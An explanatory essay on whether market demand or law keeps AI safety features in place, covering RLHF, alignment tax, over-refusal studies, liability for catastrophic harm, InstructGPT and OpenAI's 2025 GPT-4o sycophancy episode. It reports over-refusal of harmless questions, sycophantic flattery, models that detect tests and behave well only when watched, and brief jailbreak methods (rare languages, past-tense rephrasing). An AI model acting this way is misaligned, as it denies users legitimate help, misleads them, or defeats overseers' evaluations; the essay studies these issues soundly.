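# Do Markets or Laws Keep AI Models Safe? Commercial Incentives for Safety in AI Products

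## The question, the terms and the rival answers

AI developers build safety features into the models they sell. A *safety feature* is anything in a model, or in the system around it, that makes harmful behaviour less likely. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent and a filter that stops an image generator from turning a photograph of a real person into a nude.

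Developers pay for these features because customers want them, a law requires them, or the company has promised them. A *voluntary commitment* is a published safety promise that no law obliges the company to keep. Any of these pressures can weaken if customers change their minds, a government repeals or postpones a rule, or a company rewrites its policy. *Durability* refers to whether the feature stays in the product afterwards.

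People who debate AI policy often claim that features last if they improve the product but not if only the law requires them. If that is right, a government that wants lasting safety should look for ways to make safety profitable. If not, safety left to the market will depend on customer preferences, which can change from year to year.

### How a model gets its safety features

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Its developer wants a product that gives accurate and helpful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that these two aims only partly coincide (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A model trained only to predict text may answer a question with three more questions, because questions often come in lists. It will also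 continue a recipe for a bomb much as it continues a recipe for a cake.

Later stages correct this. For example, OpenAI described its method for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the Vox article *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (Belfield, 2023) summarised it. OpenAI removed toxic material from the training data. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people write sample answers for the model to copy and also rank pairs of the model's answers. The developer trains a program on the rankings to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the model until its answers score well. An automated classifier also checked answers against written rules and rewarded the model for refusing or answering appropriately. Customers could use the finished model only through OpenAI's servers, so the company could filter answers and watch for abuse.

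This training produces *instruction-following*, the tendency to do what the user asked and meant instead of just continuing the text. It also produces *refusals*, in which the model declines to answer. Belfield observed that RLHF sometimes makes a model overcautious. Refusing a harmless request is called an *over-refusal*. A *safeguard* is a separate check around the model, such as a classifier that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. The essay *ai safety is sometimes a model property* sensibly argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that no general rule determines which.

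The difference affects how durable a safeguard is. A company can quickly switch off a safeguard that runs on its servers, but removing a model's trained habit of refusing takes more training. The developer loses control of both with an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. The downloaded copy lacks the checks on the developer's servers, and whoever downloads it can train the refusals away.

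An *aligned model* does what its users and developer intend and avoids harm. These two aims can conflict, since a model that follows instructions perfectly will also follow a fraudster's. A model can also go wrong through *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it should not. The methods above do not always work. Bengio and colleagues report that users can get past the protections by writing a request in a language rare in the training data or by rephrasing a harmful question in the past tense.

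The *alignment tax* is the capability, time or money lost in making a model safer. OpenAI measured a loss of capability when it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, and it later spent six months on safety research and testing for GPT-4.

The company that bears this tax is often not the one that deals with the customer. A model developer trains the model, an application builder turns it into a product, and a *deployer* uses the product in its own work or with its own customers. Each position is a *layer*. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) objects that policy debates treat AI as one thing when a rule works quite differently depending on the layer it applies to.

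### Who suffers, and who can tell

Whether anyone will pay for a safety feature depends a good deal on who gets hurt without it. That may be the buyer, or someone who neither made nor bought the product. Economists call such *third-party harm* a negative externality, meaning a cost that the price doesn't include. Willingness to pay also depends on whether the buyer can notice that the feature is missing.

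| | The buyer suffers without it | A third party suffers without it |
|---|---|---|
| **The buyer can notice** | Instruction-following | Refusal to make sexual images of a real person |
| **The buyer can hardly notice** | Resistance to sycophancy | Safeguard against help with biological weapons |

Instruction-following is the easy case. A customer whose chatbot ignores the question knows it within a minute and can go elsewhere.

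Sycophancy also harms the buyer, though it can feel pleasant. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the other models on standard tests. A buyer comparing test scores would have seen little difference, and a user enjoying the conversation might not have noticed the errors.

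Buyers notice a safeguard against sexual images only when their request is blocked, and they experience the refusal as a defect. The person in the picture bears the harm but is not a customer, so demand from the users who care most about the safeguard pushes companies to remove it.

Few of the people who pay for an AI model notice its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Several companies added such safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. An accountant who uses one of those models to draft letters will probably never trigger the safeguards and would not notice if they were removed.

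### The durability claim, premise by premise

Suppose that a feature brings in profit *b* each year from buyers who value it, and costs *c* a year to keep, counting computing power, delay and customers lost to over-refusals. If the law requires the feature, removing it exposes the company to a penalty *F* with probability *p*. Removal may carry other costs *r*, such as the engineering work or the embarrassment of a broken promise. A company that follows its own interest keeps the feature as long as

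*b* + *pF* + *r* is greater than *c*.

That is the first premise of the durability claim. The second is that *pF* depends on the state. It drops to zero when a legislature repeals the rule, and it shrinks when a government postpones the rule or stops enforcing it. The third is that *b* does not depend on a legislature. So a feature survives repeal if *b* is greater than *c*, but it may not if it takes *b* and *pF* together to exceed *c*.

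The first premise is reasonable for companies under competition, though some managers will keep a feature out of conviction or inertia. The second is arithmetically correct but leaves out the lasting effects of a law. By the time of repeal, a company may have compliance staff, finished software and contracts that mention the feature, and another country may still require it. These effects are probably weaker in AI than in most industries, because developers replace their models often and must decide again whether to pay for safety training for each new one.

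The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also its weakest. Buyers pay for safety that they can see and that benefits them, which is only one of the table's four cells. Even there, *b* can change if tastes shift, a rival offers something cheaper, or a product once remarkable for its reliability becomes ordinary. Laws can outlast such changes. Bengio and colleagues point out that major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, which they count as a weakness because AI changes monthly. But the same slowness can protect a rule once it is in force, since repeal often has to pass through the same institutions.

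Comparing the two kinds of feature can also mislead, because legislatures seldom require what every seller already offers. Most features that end up in statutes therefore have a low *b*. If they vanish after repeal, the reason may lie more in the features than in law as a way of securing them. Without the law, they might have fared no better or never have appeared.

A fair test therefore tracks one feature as one pressure on it changes. The feature must already exist, the pressure must weaken at a known date, and the other pressures must stay roughly constant. If a developer drops a protection soon after a government stops requiring it, that supports the claim. If a protection lasts for years after repeal without customers asking for it, or a popular feature disappears when tastes shift, that counts against the claim. Clean cases are rare. For example, a company may keep a feature after an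 American rule lapses because a European rule still requires it.

The same inequality applies to voluntary commitments, but they have no *F*, only the part of *r* that comes from being seen to break one's word. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and most such measures remain voluntary. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

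### The case that safety sells

Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that a company cannot make money from a language model it has had to take offline, and that safety was a large part of why OpenAI was ahead. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, because it was producing racist statements. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in November 2022, when users showed it inventing academic papers. ChatGPT stayed online and grew to more than 100 million users. OpenAI reported that its safety work had made GPT-4 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content, and 40% more likely to give factual answers.

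The examples support something narrower than the article's title. Tay and Galactica failed in public and almost at once, and nobody could doubt whose product was at fault. Another of Belfield's examples points the other way. The weights of Meta's model LLaMA spread to the forum 4chan in early 2023, and Belfield expected people there to use them to mass-produce disinformation. Meta could not call the copies back, and the victims of any disinformation would mostly not have been its customers. Belfield also expected European and American rules to require safety testing before long, so even in this account the commercial motive does not stand alone. (The article discloses that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 lists Belfield in its acknowledgments.)

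An *alignment windfall*, the opposite of an alignment tax, is an investment that a company expects to help with alignment and also to raise its profits within about a year. The standard example is RLHF, which makes a model both less dangerous and much more pleasant to use. A more deliberate example is the research assistant Elicit, which breaks a research task into small steps that a person can check. Its users want this because their reputations depend on the results. Companies look for profit among the methods they already know, so on this view a researcher who finds a new windfall can change what companies do without any law. But young companies plan only a few months ahead, and one that discovers a windfall has a reason to keep it secret.

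In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston makes the investor's version of the argument. Ralston, a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, runs a fund that backs companies selling safety tools. He compares these companies to the cybersecurity industry, which is worth about $300 billion and lets internet businesses grow by giving customers reason to trust them. The comparison works well for harm to the buyer, because firms buy cybersecurity mainly to protect themselves. But Ralston concedes that solutions driven purely by profit are unlikely to prevent the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human existence.

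Reputation might give companies some of the incentive for safety that direct demand does not. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) grant that developers have strong incentives to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputation and bring on regulation. But fear of regulation depends on the state and lasts only as long as new rules seem likely, so a company that behaves well for this reason is not really an example of the market working alone.

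### Faults that buyers see and faults they do not

Critics of the commercial case mostly accept that some safety work is profitable, but they argue that a company guided by sales will fix only the faults that customers, journalists and testers can find. The company may then believe, or let others believe, that its model is safe when it only looks safe.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has compared alignment to a car's powertrain. On this view, companies will invest in alignment unprompted because it is part of what makes the product work, unlike airbags, which are an extra. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, an essay written in reply, argues that Ball has confused alignment with control. Control means filters, monitoring and the ability to shut a system down, all of which a seller can demonstrate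 and back with published test results. Alignment, in the essay's sense, means that the model actually shares its makers' values. No seller can yet prove that to a customer, because a model that behaves well only while someone is watching produces the same test results as one that shares those values.

Some evidence supports this worry. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes dangerous behaviour easier to miss before release. If a developer cannot tell a safe model from one that only behaves safely in tests, its customers cannot either, and the developer earns nothing from the extra money it spends on safety.

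The essay's division is a little too neat, however. Ball is right about instruction-following, the part of alignment that comes from training, is more than an outside check, and plainly attracts paying customers. The powertrain comparison applies much less to the part that protects people other than the user, since a better powertrain does not protect pedestrians.

### When the damage is larger than the company

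Ball has made that last point too, in an argument about catastrophe. Suppose that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, releases a model, and a criminal uses it for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic is worth $800 billion. A court could order it to pay the full $5 trillion, but it would go bankrupt long before it had done so, and the threat of owing the remaining trillions therefore cannot influence it. Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such harms if doing so costs them real money now. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he has since joined OpenAI. His conclusion does not contradict the powertrain comparison, because a model can serve its user superbly while the user attacks somebody else.

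Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes Ball's passage and tries to quantify "little". Much of a company's market value is goodwill that would be lost in a disaster, so Baker assumes that a firm worth $800 billion fails once it owes $400 billion. If the $5 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected loss is $500 million for society but $40 million for the company, because the company's loss is capped at $400 billion.

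The first dollars the company spends on prevention should reduce risk more than later ones, and Baker's figures fit a curve on which every $20 million spent cuts the risk tenfold. The company stops at $13.3 million, because another dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. That still leaves society with an expected loss of about $109 million. (Baker gives $122 million, which seems to include the money spent.) If the company counted everyone's losses, it would spend $35.2 million, leaving $8.7 million of expected loss. It therefore forgoes about $22 million of prevention that would remove $100 million of expected harm.

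The probability and the curve are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. But the example does show that Ball's "little incentive" is too strong, because the company spends more than a third of the ideal amount without any new law. Baker also considers the possibility that a dollar spent under compulsion achieves only half as much as one a company spends voluntarily. In that case a corrective rule costs more and leaves more damage, which is a point in favour of commercial motives where they exist.

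Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay "judgment-proof". Ben Gil Friedman, writing in Lawfare in October 2025, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. Damage on Katrina's scale falls below Baker's $400 billion ceiling, so a company of that size would have reason to take all of it into account, but a loss on the scale of Covid-19 would be forty times the ceiling.

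Friedman proposes making the leading developers jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt developer cannot pay, modeled on the associations that cover failed insurers in American states. Firms that shared this liability would also have a reason to monitor one another, according to a summary on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

Below the ceiling, the law already does some of this work. According to an article in Lawfare, a developer owes a duty of care under American tort law to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, customers or not, and may have to pay if its negligence causes physical injury or property damage. Gabriel Weil regards liability as the most direct answer to the problem, because it makes the company that created the risk pay for harm to third parties. Others, including Matthew van der Merwe and two co-authors, to whom Weil was responding, see it as a way to fill the gap until proper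 regulation arrives. Such liability also complicates the durability claim, because it is a form of legal pressure that does not depend on a single AI statute that the next legislature might repeal.

It also has weaknesses when the harm is well short of catastrophe. Victims must trace the harm to somebody's decision, but Bengio and colleagues observe that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that much of the evidence is not public. They call the result a market failure, because companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that does not. The Institute for Law & AI particularly emphasizes this race, in which young companies are spending capital quickly to win a market that might be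 worth trillions.

Governments will not necessarily do better than markets. The economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh, in a May 2026 talk published by the Australian Treasury (2026), argued that both are likely to spend too little on preventing extreme risks. Much of the benefit goes to other countries and to future generations, who cannot yet buy or vote.

### Work that replaces other work

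According to an equilibrium argument, charities and universities may struggle to make up the difference when companies spend too little on safety. A company spends on safety until spending more no longer pays, which in Baker's example happens at $13.3 million. If a charity does $5 million worth of exactly the same work and gives away the results, the company needs to spend only $8.3 million to reach the level of safety it wanted. The charity has saved the company $5 million, and total spending on safety has not changed.

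The second half of the argument is that visible, embarrassing failures alarm companies, governments and the public, and that this alarm leads to more safety effort. Outside work that prevents a small public failure may therefore also delay the response that the failure would have prompted. Over a longer period, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

Both halves of the argument rest on strong assumptions. The first assumes that the outside work is a close substitute for what the company would have done, and that the company notices it and cuts back. It therefore doesn't apply to research that no company would fund for profit, such as a long shot at deep alignment or a method for checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty. The second half assumes that small, survivable failures will come first, and it gives no weight to the people hurt by a "useful" failure.

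The same reasoning applies to regulation. A rule that requires only what companies already do for profit is redundant when it takes effect. But if customers later lose interest, *b* falls and the penalty begins to matter. The rule then preserves a feature that the market used to supply, provided the rule is still in force and somebody enforces it.

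## GPT-3 trained to follow instructions: what users preferred and what it cost

OpenAI published a detailed account of how it first built instruction-following into a product. It was already selling access to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Customers used it through an API, which let their software send text to the model. But GPT-3 had only learned to continue text. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments instead of a story. Customers could get better results by putting worked examples before each request, but this took some skill.

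*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI retrained GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT.

### Three steps of training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a screening test for recognising harmful text and responding to sensitive requests. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. The prompts came mainly from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models on the Playground, OpenAI's experimental web page.

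OpenAI trained GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method it later used for GPT-4. In the first step, GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that labelers had written for about 13,000 prompts.

In the second step, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used the comparisons to train the *reward model*, a smaller network whose scores *r* are meant to predict the labelers' choices:

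probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

In the third step, reinforcement learning, OpenAI adjusted the model to give higher-scoring answers to about 31,000 customer prompts. A model trained this way may produce strange text that scores well but isn't any good, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model drifted from the version trained in the first step.

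### What the labelers preferred

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time over GPT-3, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

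Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so these figures are unlikely to reflect only the tastes of the people who trained it. The results were also similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, so GPT-3 is unlikely to have done worse just because the prompts were written for InstructGPT.

A third objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the 85% measures the approval of paid labelers rather than customers. The labelers had not written the prompts, and they were following OpenAI's written instructions about what to value. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Their approval is still probably a good guide to what customers liked.

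### Honesty and harm

InstructGPT was also generally more truthful than GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models often answer with common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which labelers had preferred to a much larger GPT-3 but which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size.

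Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instruction. When researchers told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that instruction it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when they told it to be toxic it was much more toxic. It did not improve on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias, and the instruction to be respectful made it more biased by the same measure.

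These results make sense given what OpenAI rewarded. During training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful, and they put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

The experiment separates three properties that people often conflate, which are following instructions, being honest and refusing harmful requests. Instruction-following improved greatly. Honesty improved less, and the model could still mislead users while cooperating with them. When researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered theories that it attributed to "some experts". The model did not get better at refusing harmful requests, because OpenAI had not yet trained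 it to do so.

### The first alignment tax

The extra training took less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues put the full process for the largest model at 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse than GPT-3 on several standard academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by combining updates that favored answers the reward model scored highly with updates that trained the model to keep predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. The mixed version overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage, but still lagged on translation and two reading tests. Labelers liked it about as much as the unmixed version.

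Most customers would probably have lost little even without this repair. Question-answering and classification, which are common in academic tests because they are easy to mark, made up only about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When the researchers instead tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic tasks, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time.

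Ouyang and colleagues still thought the tax important, because a technique with a high tax might never be adopted. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT models, after more than a year of beta testing, were now the default on its API. It called this the first use of its alignment research in a product. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gave an example from Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start on theories of gravity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

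### The tax on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took up the same question for *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. They trained an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. They tried two sets of examples, one with long reasoning before each refusal and the other with a short stock thought followed by a flat refusal.

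| Model | Harmful answers to harmful questions | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| Then trained on flat refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |

The flat refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but its performance fell below where it had been before reasoning training. The reasoned refusals reduced performance much less, though the model still gave harmful answers nearly a third of the time. They lowered a second model's score on a science test by only one point, but also improved its safety less. A third model's accuracy fell by eight points, and its safety didn't improve.

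Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies examples, and concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable in the training sequence they studied. Later work suggests that much depends on the training method. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning damaged reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved both reasoning and safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to improve models' reasoning, and their safety held steady or improved on five tests designed to provoke harmful answers.

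Reinforcement learning can also weaken a model's other capabilities, however, as it did with InstructGPT. Researchers have tried several other ways of reducing the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists an earlier method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the data a model first learns from and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

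Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, try to remove the conflict between safety and reasoning at every step of training. Their method calculates one adjustment that would make the model safer and another that would make it reason better. If the two conflict, it deletes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44 to 93, while average capability fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. Two standard reinforcement learning methods that rewarded safety with a single score left capability at about 62. On the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the new method lowered the score on a broad test of knowledge by just over one point.

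The same researchers also tested the models on harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, and these results show a clear tax even though the scores above suggest that it has almost gone. The original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.7% of the questions, while the version with the high safety score refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate, and lowered the scores on two safety tests by about three points.

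*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) explains that capability tests miss this loss of usefulness because ordinary maths or knowledge questions rarely set off a model's safety training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off and do not justify assuming that the loss is unavoidable. It recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and task performance together, and the over-refusal figures are a good reason to do so.

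The drop in test scores from training models to follow instructions has become small where developers work to limit it. For a company deciding what to sell, refusals are the larger worry.

### How users vote on refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and choose the better one or declare a tie. He kept the 49,938 comparisons with a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with 88% accuracy.

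The classifier separated *ethical refusals*, where the model declined because a request was unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, from *technical refusals*, where it lacked the ability or information. It also identified *disclaimers*, where the model stated a reservation but attempted the task.

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Wins overall | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | – |
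| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

(Normal answers win only 36% of the time because nearly a third of their comparisons end in ties.)

Pasch found that the reason for refusing mattered. After controlling for the models involved and the length of their answers, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Users may feel judged by "that would be inappropriate" but not by "I have no access to live prices".

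Many of these refusals were probably mistakes. OpenAI's automatic moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts, 11% on flagged prompts, and 15% on prompts flagged as seeking help with illegal activity. Voters were somewhat more forgiving when the refusal had an obvious justification, but they still chose the other answer more than twice as often as the refusal.

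Longer ethical refusals also did noticeably better than shorter ones. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with about 480 participants, found that participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in whether participants thought a response ethically appropriate, while the user's intent explained almost none. This suggests that customers may not reward a model for telling dangerous users from innocent ones.

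Users can also prefer a fabricated answer to an honest refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with fabricated ones and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants who received no refusals were still slightly more satisfied overall. Training on human ratings can reward pleasing answers over true ones, which is also how it can produce sycophancy.

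Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, but the models' ratings do not reflect users' dislike of ethical refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rated these refusals significantly more favourably than people did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. A company that relied on AI judges alone could therefore overestimate how well customers would receive its refusals.

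### From votes to behaviour

A user can vote against a refusal and still keep using the model, so votes don't show whether refusals make people leave. Simply counting who leaves would mislead, because people who send risky prompts tend to have shorter conversations whatever the model replies. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead compared conversations that began with nearly identical prompts. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. This let him estimate how much the refusal itself changed the chance that the user would send another message.

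He applied the method to two public collections of conversations covering 15 models. Some models appeared in both collections or in two samples from one of them, and 13 combinations of model and sample had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The adjustment reduced the gap for Koala-13B, an early open chat model, from 21 points to 3.

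For GPT-4, the loss fell from 17.4 points in the March 2023 version to 13.4 in November and 9.8 in January 2024. Kireyev's method cannot separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of its wording, so better wording is only one possible explanation for the fall. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal with general users but 2.9 in a sample weighted towards risky prompts, which suggests the loss depends partly on the audience. Both collections came from research-related sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. A person who abandons one conversation may well come back the next day, so these figures do not measure cancelled subscriptions.

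### Preference and purchase

None of these studies observed anyone buying a model. Arena voters see no price, do not know which company made the answer, and have no software to rebuild if they switch. Their votes can show which differences people notice and care about when everything else is hidden, but not how much a customer would pay for them.

Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data. If each one lowers a model's chance of winning by 28 to 37 percentage points, a model that refuses at that rate loses only about one percentage point from its overall win rate. If its other answers were modestly better than its competitors', that would more than make up for the loss.

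Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, reached a compatible result by fitting an economic model to votes from the same site. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but gave better answers and kept larger estimated market shares. Their refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Requiring every model to follow the same refusal policy could reduce that competition and increase the proprietary models' share. Strict developers might therefore gain from a rule that applied to everyone, although the study estimated market shares from votes, not sales.

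The people who judge a model's answers may also not be the ones who pay for it. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a business customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want. Conversely, a company might buy a model that is more cautious than its users would like because it worries more about embarrassment than about irritating them.

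Instruction-following avoids nearly all these complications. Both the business paying for the model and the person using it want this feature. The benefit *b* is large, and the cost *c* was less than 2% of GPT-3's training computation plus lower scores on academic tests, which OpenAI mostly reversed. OpenAI therefore had reason to keep the feature even with the legal penalty *F* at zero, and no law required it to make InstructGPT the default. Developers keep training new models to follow instructions because few people would pay for a chatbot that didn't.

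The same commercial incentive did little to protect third parties. In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that models trained to follow instructions might be easier to misuse, and it called reliable refusal an open research problem. In the meantime, it relied on reviewing customers' applications before they went live, filtering unsafe outputs and monitoring for abuse. The labelers' preferences had not measured any of these safeguards.

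## GPT-4o's flattery: when users prefer the less safe model

InstructGPT learned from the preferences of about 40 paid labelers. By 2025 OpenAI could also learn from ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users, who could rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That April it gave those ratings a bigger part in training GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model. The updated model was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

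### The April 2025 update

OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's flattery. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described how training combined several reward signals, which scored answers for such things as correctness, safety and whether users liked them.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

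The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a small share of its users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, by then an important measure of success inside the company.

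Some staff who chatted with the model before launch warned that it felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, yet none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against users' approval and released the model.

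The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. When one asked, as a joke, about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

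Customers had therefore forced a correction in three days without a regulator's help, but it was only partial. Public ridicule removed the flattery that was obvious in screenshots and left milder flattery in place. OpenAI restored a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding. That version remained the default for hundreds of millions of people until August.

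### The model that users wanted back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

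Some customers hated the change because they found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. After many requests from paying customers, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In October Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users also gained a choice of personalities.

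That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The reporting includes no usage figures for the two models, so it shows what OpenAI's managers believed but not how much use they actually lost because of the safer model.

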